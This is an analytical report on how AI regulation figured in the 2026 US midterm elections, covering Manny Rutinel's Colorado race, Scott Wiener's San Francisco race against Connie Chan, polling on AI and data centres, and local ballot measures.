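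On immigration, Rutinel was usually the one attacking. He accused the Trump administration of terrorising Latino families and wanted to require warrants and visible identification for ICE officers. His background supported this message. The Associated Press reports that he stressed his working-class upbringing by a single mother, herself an immigrant from Latin America. In his speeches he often recalled working at McDonald's and selling his plasma as a teenager to help pay his family's bills.

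Both candidates had enough money to reach voters. By mid-October, Rutinel's campaign had raised about $9.5 million and Evans's about $7.2 million. Between the primary and early October, outside groups spent about another $11 million on the race, more than on any other contest in the state.

A mid-September poll for a conservative group that supported Evans showed him ahead by 48% to 46%, well within the margin of error. By late October, the main forecasters considered Rutinel the slight favourite. The size of his win was more surprising than the win itself, though Doerfler calls the result an upset. Rutinel won by almost 15 points in a district where no one had previously won by a full point.

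Most of Rutinel's gain can be explained by a shift that helped Democrats throughout Colorado. They won seven of the state's eight House seats, up from four. Their lead over Republicans in the statewide House vote grew by about 12 points from 2024, and the swing toward them in the 8th District was nearly 16. Barton credits Rutinel's effort to present himself as a moderate, which may have reassured some voters and at least gave him an answer to the attacks on his past.

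That leaves about four points for everything particular to this race, including the candidates, their money and the district's large Latino population. Fred Sandoval, a Rutinel supporter from Thornton, told The Colorado Sun on primary night that Evans was weakened by "his allegiance to Trump". A swing this large fits his view better than it fits any theory about AI, though the totals cannot show why individuals changed their votes.

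### How often did the candidates mention AI?

Reports of the main campaign events suggest that the candidates rarely discussed AI. The Colorado Sun's account of the May forum covers taxes, child care, the refinery, Social Security, guns, housing and immigration, but does not mention AI or data centres. Axios' *Rutinel and Bird take a negative race face-to-face* (2026) describes the same event as a series of attacks over immigration.

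Immigration and the candidates' legislative records also dominated a televised debate in June, according to The Denver Gazette's *Sparks fly in debate between Democrats in Colorado’s 8th CD primary*. Colorado Pols, a liberal political blog, quoted an account of a debate in which the two discussed impeaching President Trump, redrawing the state's congressional districts and putting a nuclear reactor in the 8th.

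The advertisements that reporters described were about ICE and Medicaid. In his reported remarks on primary night, Rutinel talked about health care, food aid, Social Security, corruption and his own life. Republicans attacked him that night over his diet, his environmental activism and his supposed socialism. Gruters accused him of working to "raise costs and kill jobs". Businesses had said something similar about the Colorado AI Act, but Gruters's examples were veganism and the Green New Deal.

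Journalists raised AI more often than the candidates did. The Colorado Sun asked 20 questions in its primary guide, and the last two were about data centres and AI. Axios covered the money from the technology industry. In October *The New York Times* published an article on AI and the district's election, so voters who followed the race closely could have learned about Rutinel's record. There is no full count of the advertisements, leaflets and speeches, and some may have mentioned the law, but it was clearly not a main subject in either campaign.

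Both sides had practical reasons to avoid discussing the AI law. Colorado never enforced it, so Rutinel could not point to anyone it had helped. Evans could have attacked it as bad for business, but legislators from both parties, including Rutinel, had voted to replace it. Immigration and the cost of health care were also far easier to explain in a 30-second ad than a repealed law about automated decisions.

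### What Rutinel wants Congress to do

Rutinel has said less about federal AI policy than Scott Wiener, and his proposals are much less specific. He told The Colorado Sun that in Congress he would look to laws like those he had supported in Colorado, which he said protected the public and set "a reasonable floor" for every business.

His argument was partly economic. Without common rules, a company that pays to test its hiring software for discrimination may lose business to a competitor that does not. Rutinel said that a minimum standard would stop companies from undercutting those that were "doing the right thing". A federal rule would cost competitors money too, though companies could respond that it would cost them money whether or not their competitors followed it.

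It is unclear which Colorado law Rutinel would use as a model for a federal law. He voted for both the 2024 act and its lighter replacement, and a federal version of the 2024 act would require much more of employers and banks.

His answer also did not address federal preemption. Congress could set minimum requirements for businesses and still forbid states to require more. Rutinel's record suggests he would want states to keep that power, though he did not say so in the interview.

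During the campaign he also supported transparency rules for AI models and protection for whistleblowers, which are closer to California's SB 53 than to the law he sponsored. His support for both these policies and his own law could make him useful to Democrats who want a single AI bill covering discrimination and catastrophic risks.

Rutinel's influence will depend partly on his committee assignments. At the May forum, he said he wanted to join Energy and Commerce and the Oversight Committee. Energy and Commerce, where Evans sat, handles much of the House's technology legislation and produced the 2025 ban on state AI laws. Rutinel does not inherit Evans's seat, and Democratic leaders will have many other members to consider. A seat on the committee would let him help write any new preemption bill before it reached the House floor.

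## How did Scott Wiener win San Francisco's seat?

Scott Wiener led the race from the start. He already represented the whole city in the state Senate and had more than three times as much money behind him as his opponent, Connie Chan. AI was a much bigger issue in San Francisco than in Colorado's 8th District. But both candidates wanted to regulate it and argued over who would be tougher on the industry, so voters who wanted lighter rules had no obvious candidate in November.

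### From the launch to the primary

When Wiener launched his campaign on 22 October 2025, Nancy Pelosi had not yet said whether she would run again. Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat* (2025) introduced him as the author of California's 2018 net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that he had been raising money for a possible run since 2023 and had collected more than $1 million by the end of September.

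Pelosi announced in November that she would retire after nearly 40 years in Congress (McMenamin, 2026), and Wiener said donations then sped up. Chan joined the race the same month. She represented one of the eleven districts on the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, and had never run in a larger area. KQED wrote that she might struggle to raise money but noted her close ties to local unions. Wiener had also been a supervisor before he won his state Senate seat in 2016.

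The third leading candidate was Saikat Chakrabarti, a former software engineer and congressional aide worth more than $100 million. Few people knew what to expect from the race. Ballotpedia's *Scott Wiener (D) and Connie Chan (D) advanced from the top-two primary* (2026) quotes Joe Eskenazi of the news site Mission Local: "Nobody still in the business has run a real San Francisco congressional race."

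Pelosi endorsed Chan on 18 May, two weeks before the primary. Eight Democrats, two Republicans and an independent were on the ballot on 2 June. Because California's top two finishers advance to the general election and Wiener was ahead, the main contest was for second place. *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026) gives preliminary results of 41% for Wiener, about 29% for Chan and nearly 15% for Chakrabarti. Mission Local (2026) reported that Chakrabarti conceded the next morning. Pelosi's endorsement may have helped Chan pull ahead of him, but the vote totals don't measure its effect.

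### What divided the two Democrats

Wiener and Chan disagreed most about housing. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit California news site, called housing and urban development "the major fault line" and said the candidates' records on affordable housing could decide the race. Wiener had made his name in the state Senate with laws to get more homes built. Chan focused more on protecting tenants and neighbourhoods from the effects of development.

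Wiener and Chan were both firmly liberal and called themselves progressives. James Christopher, a Democratic strategist, told the Washington Examiner that they differed mainly over "what liberal government should actually do". Wiener campaigned on construction and on making government work better. Chan wanted government to do more to shield residents from the economic forces that were changing the city, including the technology industry.

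| | Scott Wiener | Connie Chan |
|---|---|---|
| Main message on housing | Build more | Protect tenants, build affordable homes |
| Union support | North Coast States Carpenters Union | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, San Francisco Labor Council |
| Other notable endorsements | California Democratic Party, *San Francisco Chronicle*, Sierra Club | Nancy Pelosi, Senator Adam Schiff, Representative Ro Khanna |
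| Record on AI | Wrote SB 53 | Cited a city ban on using AI to set rents |
| National moratorium on data centres | Against | For, until Congress passes comprehensive rules |
| Technology money | More than $3 million in support from Public First | Pledged to refuse corporate PAC money |

Most of organised labour supported Chan, but the carpenters, whose members build housing, supported Wiener, whose main issue is housing. The state party and groups that campaign for more housing also supported him. Pelosi endorsed Chan, raised money for her and appeared with her, and Pelosi's communications director, Ian Krager, took leave to join Chan's campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *In Pelosi's district, a battle over the future of San Francisco Democrats*.

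Gilman (2026) reported in *AI was the hot new topic at San Francisco’s first congressional debate* that both candidates also clarified their positions on Israel in their televised debate on 1 October.

### Who would be tougher on AI?

The debate took place just before ballots went out to voters. Both candidates rejected President Trump's recent suggestion that AI companies could regulate themselves. According to Miller (2026), in *Two progressives, one congressional seat*, they agreed on little else, and each tried to show that the other could not be trusted on AI safety.

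Wiener relied on his record. He said several other states had "copied and pasted" SB 53, his 2025 law on frontier models, and accused Chan of criticising from the sidelines when she had "never lifted a finger for AI safety regulation". His claim about copying is at least partly right, because New York took much of the text of its amended RAISE Act from California. Miller adds that Governor Newsom, who vetoed Wiener's stricter SB 1047 in 2024, had since adopted many of its ideas.

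Chan answered by citing a 2024 San Francisco law that banned landlords from using AI to set rents. The reply was weak because Aaron Peskin, her former boss on the Board of Supervisors, had written the law, and the city had not enforced it against anyone by August 2026. But the example suited her campaign because many voters paid rent every month, while SB 53 deals with catastrophes that have not happened.

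Their clearest policy disagreement was over data centres. In August, Mission Local (2026) asked both candidates about a national moratorium on the construction of large AI data centres. Chan supported one until Congress passed comprehensive rules on AI's economic, environmental and safety impacts. She argued that the United States could lead in AI "without asking working people and communities to bear the costs".

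Wiener opposed a blanket moratorium on data centres, although he did not want them built in unsuitable places or raising electricity bills. He argued that AI companies were already building overseas, and that driving more of the work abroad could leave American regulators with less leverage. The argument is strongest for the cap on computing power he called for after the election, since the government could enforce a cap more easily at sites in the United States. It is weaker for a law like SB 53, which puts duties on the companies that develop models, wherever their computers are.

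Chan had told Mission Local in April that she was "skeptical" about AI and would work in Congress to limit job losses from it. She was the only candidate to sign the AI Pact, a pledge to put people first and hold AI companies accountable. The pledge committed her to much less than a law would, but it gave her something to set against Wiener's record.

In August, Wiener's campaign released a parody chatbot of Chan. Krager, speaking for Chan's campaign, objected that it was "never a good idea for a man to put words in a woman's mouth" and said the chatbot's answers were false and had racist and sexist undertones. 48 Hills (2026), a left-wing local site, also found that the chatbot misrepresented Chan's record, though the writer disclosed that his daughter worked for Chan's campaign. Although the parody had little to do with the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53, Krager used it to say that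 Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI".

### Public First's money and Wiener's reply

Krager's accusation was about Public First, the network that received large donations from Anthropic. When Gazetteer SF, another local outlet, covered the chatbot, it put the network's support for Wiener at $500,000. By the end of the campaign the figure was more than $3 million, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), so most of the money probably came in the last three months. Spending by AI safety groups also surged generally that autumn.

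Newsroom America reports the size of the spending but not the content of the advertisements, so it is unclear whether they mentioned AI. The network often campaigned on other subjects elsewhere, but it had more reason to mention AI in San Francisco, where both candidates were already discussing it.

Chan told Mission Local that politicians should not be able to claim to support AI regulation "while being bankrolled by Big Tech billionaires and corporate special interests". Wiener responded in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* after the election, attributing the group's support to his record and saying he was the first American legislator to write an AI law and get it passed.

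Wiener's claim to be first is true of frontier AI safety laws, but Colorado and Utah had already passed other kinds of AI law. His explanation of the network's motive is plausible because he began writing strict AI bills before Public First existed, but it doesn't resolve the worry about company influence. His votes will be better evidence on that, and his first comments after winning were not friendly to Anthropic.

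In the same interview, he discussed a new report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many people had read the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes meaningfully to its own advancement. Wiener called it "very concerning" and said, "We need to slow this down." If Congress did what he asked, Anthropic would be one of the first companies affected.

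Public First's money was also a modest part of Wiener's advantage. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, count at least $18 million spent to support Wiener and $5 million to support Chan. If the $18 million includes Public First's spending, the group contributed about a sixth of it. Without that money, Wiener would still have had about three times as much spending behind him as Chan.

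### Why did Leading the Future not attack him?

Leading the Future, which spent $8 million against Alex Bores, does not appear to have spent anything against Wiener, and does not seem to have explained why. Wiener would have been a natural target because he wrote the only one of the three state laws that was in force.

One possible reason is that attacking him would have helped Chan, who wanted to stop data centres from being built. A national moratorium could cost AI investors far more than SB 53. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in New York the network attacked Bores even though his main opponent also supported a moratorium.

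Wiener's large lead in June may have mattered more. An expensive attack would probably have failed, and its failure would have shown other legislators that they could write AI laws and still win. The network had also grown more cautious after the primaries and mostly backed likely winners.

### The November vote

Wiener held a steady lead in the polls throughout the race, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). This seems inconsistent with reports that called the contest tight. Chan was still a serious opponent because she had Pelosi's endorsement and the unions' support.

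Chan conceded on the evening of 4 November, when officials had counted an estimated 57% of the votes. Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5%, or 97,876 votes to 78,594 (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*). Chan expected the gap to narrow but no longer saw a way to win. By these figures, she would have needed about 57% of the remaining ballots.

Comparing this count with the primary suggests how Chan lost. About 30% of primary voters had chosen someone other than Wiener or Chan. Chan needed roughly 21 of those points to reach a majority, but she gained 15 or 16, while Wiener gained 14 or 15. The comparison is rough because neither count was final and different people vote in November. Still, it is consistent with Wiener having a large enough lead to win by splitting undecided voters and the losing candidates' supporters about evenly with Chan.

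Turnout also helped Wiener, who won by large margins in parts of the city with many voters, according to Waldron's *Maps* (2026). He will be the first openly gay person to represent San Francisco in Congress.

Zhou and Gilman attribute the result to Wiener's experience, money and head start. These advantages reinforced one another because Wiener, as a state senator for the whole city, could begin raising money two years before a supervisor from one district entered the race. Endorsements from retiring members do not seem to have been decisive in 2026. Jerry Nadler's choice won in Manhattan by about four points, and Pelosi's choice lost in San Francisco by a wider margin.

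### Where did AI rank among voters' concerns?

No public poll seems to have asked San Francisco voters to rank AI against housing, the cost of living or other issues, so the evidence that AI mattered to them is indirect. In September, *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) described canvassers learning how to answer voters' questions about AI, which suggests that some voters were raising the subject.

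Journalists also gave AI plenty of attention. Miller called it a central issue in the debate, and two weeks later KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026) covered the candidates' plans and mentioned fears of mass job losses, automated theft of private data and computer-driven nuclear war. But reporters and debate moderators choose their own subjects. Many of San Francisco's voters work in or near the AI industry, so their interest in AI might be unusual, and it may not have decided their vote.

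Even a voter who cared only about AI could have chosen either candidate. Someone worried about catastrophic risk had good reason to prefer Wiener, who had passed a law on it. Someone worried about jobs, electricity bills or corporate influence might have preferred Chan. Chan's supporters also had differing records on AI regulation. Pelosi, her most important supporter, had opposed SB 1047, while Khanna, who also endorsed her, had proposed the kind of federal regulator that Wiener wants.

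### What Wiener wants Congress to do

Wiener's federal plans go well beyond SB 53. In the *MIT Technology Review* interview, he called for a strong federal AI regulator and pointed to Khanna's legislation. He also supported whistleblower protections, requirements to test and audit models, and a kill switch. SB 1047, which was stricter than SB 53, included outside audits and a shutdown requirement, so he is in effect proposing parts of that bill at the federal level.

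Under the technology platform that Scott Wiener's campaign (2026) published before the primary, a civilian part of the government would oversee the regulator. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to federal authorities, much as SB 53 already requires in California. They would also have to publish their complete model specifications, which set out how a model should behave. Companies could remove sensitive trade secrets from the public version, but the regulator could still read them.

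The platform then says that "transparency is not enough" and that developers should have to meet minimum safety standards, which would be the largest change. Under SB 53, a weak framework can be legal if the company publishes and follows it. A federal standard could make the weak framework itself a violation, but Congress would have to decide who sets the standard and how a regulator could test whether a model meets it.

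Wiener sees no conflict between federal rules and state laws. In May he told Mission Local (2026) that in an ideal world the country would have federal standards for AI, data privacy and social media. He also wanted to extend California's net neutrality law nationwide. He had passed that law after the first Trump administration removed the federal rules, in what he called a "brutal fight" with telecom and cable companies. That experience helps explain why he opposes broad preemption. California could not have replaced those rules if Congress had barred states from acting.

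Pho (2026) notes in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that Wiener joins a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI comprehensively, but that his California record does not guarantee him, as a new member, any power over the result. House leaders decide who sits on the important committees, and longer-serving members usually chair them. The select committee on AI that Wiener hopes to join does not exist yet.

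He will also need help from people who endorsed Chan, including Khanna and Schiff, two of California's best-known Democrats in Congress. Wiener already supports Khanna's approach to a regulator, so they have an obvious subject to work on together. Wiener told Mission Local in May that a "growing chorus" in Congress, especially among newer members, wanted technology to serve the public. However, newer members rarely control which bills reach the floor.

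President Trump is a larger obstacle. He has called concerns about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax" and could veto any bill that Democrats passed. In the interview, Wiener acknowledged this and Congress's poor record of regulating technology companies, and said he hoped it would not take a disaster to make Trump act. Wiener's district is so Democratic that he could stay long enough to gain seniority, as Pelosi did, but he had wanted Congress to act decisively before the end of 2026.

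## What did voters say about AI and its regulation?

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and large majorities wanted the federal government to keep it under human control. Far fewer chose a candidate mainly because of AI. Pollsters do not seem to have asked about state AI laws in any public poll that autumn, so any account of voters' views on those laws is a guess based on their answers to other questions.

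Polls about AI can measure how concerned voters are, whether they support regulation, or how much AI affects their choice of candidate. Reports on the midterms often confused these. A voter can worry about AI and want strict rules for it, but still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

### Concern about AI

The best survey of public concern about AI comes from the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. From 24 to 28 September, the center interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly, and most of the rest thought the pace was about right.

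The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and would be larger for one party's supporters, so the true Republican figure could be slightly below half. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), written for Semafor, reported another September poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC interviewed adults in general rather than just voters, and the two polls may also have offered different answer choices, so it is safer to say that between half and two-thirds of the public held this view than to rely on the 64% alone.

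People who agree that AI is moving too fast can have different fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate and taking his job (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met voters who felt the world was "less and less in their control" but weren't angry about any particular use of AI.

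None of the three state laws would do much for Theusch. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with catastrophes, and the Colorado AI Act dealt with discrimination, which isn't among the priorities Labow describes. General unease about AI could make voters more open to such laws, but it doesn't show that they want these particular laws.

### Support for regulation

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the federal government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Around half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, but differed more over the environment and foreign competition.

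These answers show what people care about, but respondents could call a goal important without giving anything up for it. Someone could want human control over AI and still oppose a law that made AI products more expensive or delayed them. The surveys that Chris Stewart of Public First cited are stronger evidence of support for regulation, because they mentioned the drawback of slower development.

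*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported an October survey in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. This is closer to a view on policy, but voters who hold it might find SB 53 much too weak, because the law lets companies build such systems if they publish their safety plans and report incidents.

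After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on. AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The result is good evidence that AI companies had become about as unpopular as some long-standing political targets, but weaker evidence about what rules people wanted, because the question presupposed that Democrats should crack down on some industry.

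Transformer published a poll with PF Global under the headline that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. It ran in a series on the 2028 election, alongside an article by Trahan (2026), *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. The poll doesn't show whether voters want states to regulate AI, because a slowdown is a much stronger policy than anything in SB 53 and a question about the next president concerns federal action.

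Voters can also want the government to act on AI without trusting politicians to do it well. In the AP-NORC survey, 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved, though much of the disapproval may have reflected his general unpopularity. But only 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans on AI, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

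### Do voters want states to keep their own AI laws?

No public poll from autumn 2026 seems to have asked voters whether they want states to keep their own AI rules or prefer one federal standard. Nor does any seem to have asked people in Colorado, California or New York whether they had heard of their state's law. These are the most important gaps in the evidence, because the AI industry and the legislators who wrote state laws disagreed mainly about federal preemption.

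AP-NORC's question about federal priorities can't be used to tell whether voters support state AI laws. A supporter of SB 53 and a supporter of the ten-year ban on state AI laws could both want the federal government to keep AI under human control.

Even a direct question would need careful wording. Many people would probably choose "one national standard" for companies over "50 different sets of rules", but many of the same people would probably say no if a pollster asked whether Congress should stop states from protecting their residents. Respondents wouldn't learn from either question that a federal law can set a minimum and let states require more, as Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would.

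Few people may have known enough about the laws to have a settled opinion, since only SB 53 was in force and it mostly governs documents that a handful of companies produce. A pollster would have to describe a law before asking about it, and the answers would depend heavily on the description.

### Where the 56% figure came from

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI or data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026), a post on a technology blog. After the election, the figure circulated as a claim that 56% of voters had cited AI in their vote. EPIC, the civil liberties group, reposted that claim on 6 November under the Tech Insider headline *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win*.

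Voters were rating a subject that the pollster had raised, although the word "cite" suggests that they brought up AI themselves. The 56% combines two possible answers. A voter who called data centres a major factor could presumably have said the same about inflation, immigration and health care.

The question was also probably not about AI in general. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the same result as being about "AI data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* does too, and reports from its own exit polls that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. American television networks have often shared their exit polling, so the NBC and CBS results may come from the same interviews.

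If that description is right, someone who was angry about a data centre near their home would count towards the 56% even if they had no opinion on chatbots, hiring software or frontier models. The figure measures how many voters agreed that data centres mattered to them, not how many wanted AI regulated or would have voted differently without the issue.

Trahan claimed more than the poll supports. In her article, she combined the exit polls with the local votes on data centres and concluded it was "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won". Many of those candidates did win, but so did Democrats in general, and the exit poll question, as reported, did not mention rules.

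### How much did AI count in the vote?

Polls that made voters choose a single issue produced very different numbers.

| Poll | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Rate AI or data centres as a factor in their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
| NBC News poll, October | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| Cygnal poll, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1% AI |

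Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, said AI was "literally the bottom option". These results are compatible with the exit poll, because a voter worried about a rising electricity bill could call data centres a major factor but choose the cost of living when allowed only one answer. Blue Rose Research's earlier survey showed a similar pattern, in which AI was quickly gaining importance but still ranked low.

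Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports building data centres, argues that the low figures understate the issue. It points out that almost nobody would have named data centres in 2024, and that anger about them adds to a wider anger about prices. The first point is fair, but the second is harder to test because a voter who chose the cost of living may have been thinking about rent or food. No poll could disprove it if every worry about prices were counted as a worry about data centres.

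The other exit poll results support the lower estimates of AI's importance. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports, using NBC's data, that voters were most concerned about the economy. CBS News also concluded that economic issues had hurt the Republicans.

CBS found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway.

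Groups with a stake in the issue published more dramatic results. Climate Power, an advocacy group, said that an exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). AP-NORC had found the parties almost level on AI in September, but it asked about AI as a whole and interviewed adults nationwide. Knox also reports that voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue, so the lead on data centres may reflect a general preference for Democrats as much as views on data centres.

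Friedman cites a Data for Progress poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio in which roughly three in four voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was backing that candidate. But the networks advertised under names that few voters would connect with AI. People who tell a pollster they would be less likely to support a candidate may also still vote for that candidate when the alternative belongs to the other party.

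### The data centre ballot measures

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure requiring reviews of data centres and other developments. Reason's article, published the day after the vote, listed two exceptions, probably because some results were incomplete.

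Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a *Newsweek* event that Democrats and Republicans did not vote very differently in the places that passed restrictions on data centres. Their representatives in Congress were further apart. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members on data centres from 1 (sceptics) to 5 (boosters), and Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

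The 41 places were not a random sample of the country, because a local measure usually reaches the ballot after someone has proposed a data centre or residents have organised against one. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that data centre regulation was not on most ballots. But national surveys also show opposition. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community.

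The measures are therefore strong evidence that people don't want data centres nearby, but weak evidence of what they think about laws such as SB 53, because the main objections to data centres have little to do with what AI models can do. According to Reason, voters worry most that data centres will raise electricity prices. Others object to the centres' water use, their effect on the environment, or the loss of land to a large building that employs few people. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centres "soulless" and said that "nobody actually works" there.

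SB 53 sets duties for AI developers. It would not lower electricity bills or stop data centres from being built, and a county ban on data centres would not change those duties. Data centres may also run services unrelated to frontier AI. When Buchanan's participants heard that data centres support GPS and Netflix, they replied that those services already worked fine without more data centres.

Politicians also treated data centres and AI regulation as separate issues. Wiener opposed a national moratorium on data centres. Evans wanted to protect households from the centres' power costs but had voted for the bill containing the ban on state AI laws.

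Still, the ballot measures have some bearing on AI. Persily argued that broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centres, and some of Buchanan's participants feared that the centres would expand surveillance. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future", including debates about inequality and the power of technology billionaires. Most people can vote on a data centre but have no way to vote on a frontier model. Distrust of AI companies probably influenced some of the 40 results, though the vote totals can't distinguish it from worry about electricity bills.

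### What campaigns chose to advertise

Campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so their advertisements are some evidence of what they thought voters cared about. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns advertised on what it calls "tech accountability". Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation of large technology companies, and it published the count to persuade Democrats to keep using the message.

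Its introduction lists more than 130 Democratic campaigns that used the message, but its detailed figures show 125, along with 28 Republican campaigns. These 153 campaigns were in 136 races, so both parties used the message in 17 races, and only Republicans used it in 11.

The difference between the parties is large, but the method may exaggerate it. The group searched the captions of television and radio broadcasts from 1 July to 30 October, and Meta's and Google's libraries of political advertisements. In those libraries it gave priority to candidates and to groups such as End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, which mostly support Democrats, so it may have missed more Republican advertisements than Democratic ones. The group says it could not search streaming television, so the true total for both parties is probably higher.

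The count measures how many campaigns used the theme, so a candidate who ran one online advertisement about data centres counts the same as one who campaigned mainly on them. Tech Oversight cites estimates of $60 million in spending on such advertisements across more than 130 races.

Reason, citing the *New York Post*, reports that operatives from both parties said just before the election that attacks on data centres were performing poorly and that candidates had begun to talk about data centres less. It also cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The advertisements may not have been the reason, because campaigns advertise most in close races, where margins are likely to be smaller.

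Many of the advertisements were about AI only indirectly. Tech Oversight searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", and found that the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. In Alaska, for example, Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centres for rising bills. A few candidates warned about the dangers of AI itself. None of the listed search terms refers to state AI laws or preemption, so an advertisement praising SB 53 would have been counted only if it also included a term such as "big tech".

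## Did a record of writing AI law help or hurt the candidates?

Writing an AI law does not seem to have won or lost many votes for any of the three candidates. Manny Rutinel's gain in Colorado was close to the Democrats' national gain, and Scott Wiener and Alex Bores both faced opponents who also wanted to regulate AI. The clearest effect was on campaign spending. Groups and donors concerned about AI spent roughly $22 million to help the three men, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores.

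### How each side explained the results

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Representative Lori Trahan saw them as an instruction from voters, writing that Americans "are done letting AI companies set the rules" and that candidates who promised AI rules had won. Both had a reason to favor this interpretation, since Public First raises money to elect such candidates and Trahan wants Congress to pass her bill. They could still be right, but to show it they would need to compare candidates who promised AI rules with similar candidates who didn't.

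In the *TIME* article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) makes the narrower claim that anger over data centres helped Democrats win key races. This could be true even if no candidate gained votes from a state AI law. Wiener, who wrote the best-known state AI law still in force, opposed a national moratorium on data centres.

Other observers thought AI had little to do with how people voted. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote. Smith writes in the legal publication Lawfare that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaigns, but that the elections may prove a turning point for the industry. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote, apparently because investors expected large consequences.

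These two judgements are compatible, because an election can change AI policy by changing which party controls Congress, even if hardly anyone voted because of AI. Gardner's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) also treats AI's role in voters' decisions and the election's effect on policy as separate subjects. Trahan's article conflates the two, and much of the disagreement about the midterms comes from doing so.

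Others think the industry's money achieved little. *WIRED* concluded that Leading the Future had not really affected the midterms. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) argues that crypto and AI groups mostly backed losers in the races where their money could have made a difference.

Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment shortly before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and it does not seem to have published a detailed account of the results since. Its fullest explanation is still its spokesman Josh Vlasto's statement after the June primary that the network backs candidates who support a national framework. If that was the aim, every ally who won a safe seat counts as a success, and the network never had to show that voters disliked the RAISE Act. But that aim doesn't explain why the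 network spent $8 million against one state legislator and endorsed none of his opponents.

### What Rutinel's swing shows

Of the three results, only Rutinel's victory can be compared with the national trend, because only he faced a Republican. That trend strongly favored Democrats. They won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, a net gain of at least 45 and the biggest majority for either party since the 1990 election. They won the national House vote by 14 points, the widest margin since 1974, and gained nine Senate seats.

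Gabe Evans won Colorado's 8th District by 0.8 points in 2024, and Rutinel won it by 14.9 points in 2026. The swing, or change in the Democrat's lead over the Republican, was 15.7 points. The table compares this swing with those in other contests.

| Contest | 2024 result | 2026 result | Swing to Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 8th District | Republican by 0.8 | Democrat by 14.9 | 15.7 points |
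| US House, national vote | Republicans by 2.6 | Democrats by 14.2 | 16.8 points |
| US House, all of Colorado | Democrats by 11.8 | Democrats by 23.8 | 12.0 points |
| Colorado state House | Democrats by 8.6 | Democrats by 21.4 | 12.8 points |
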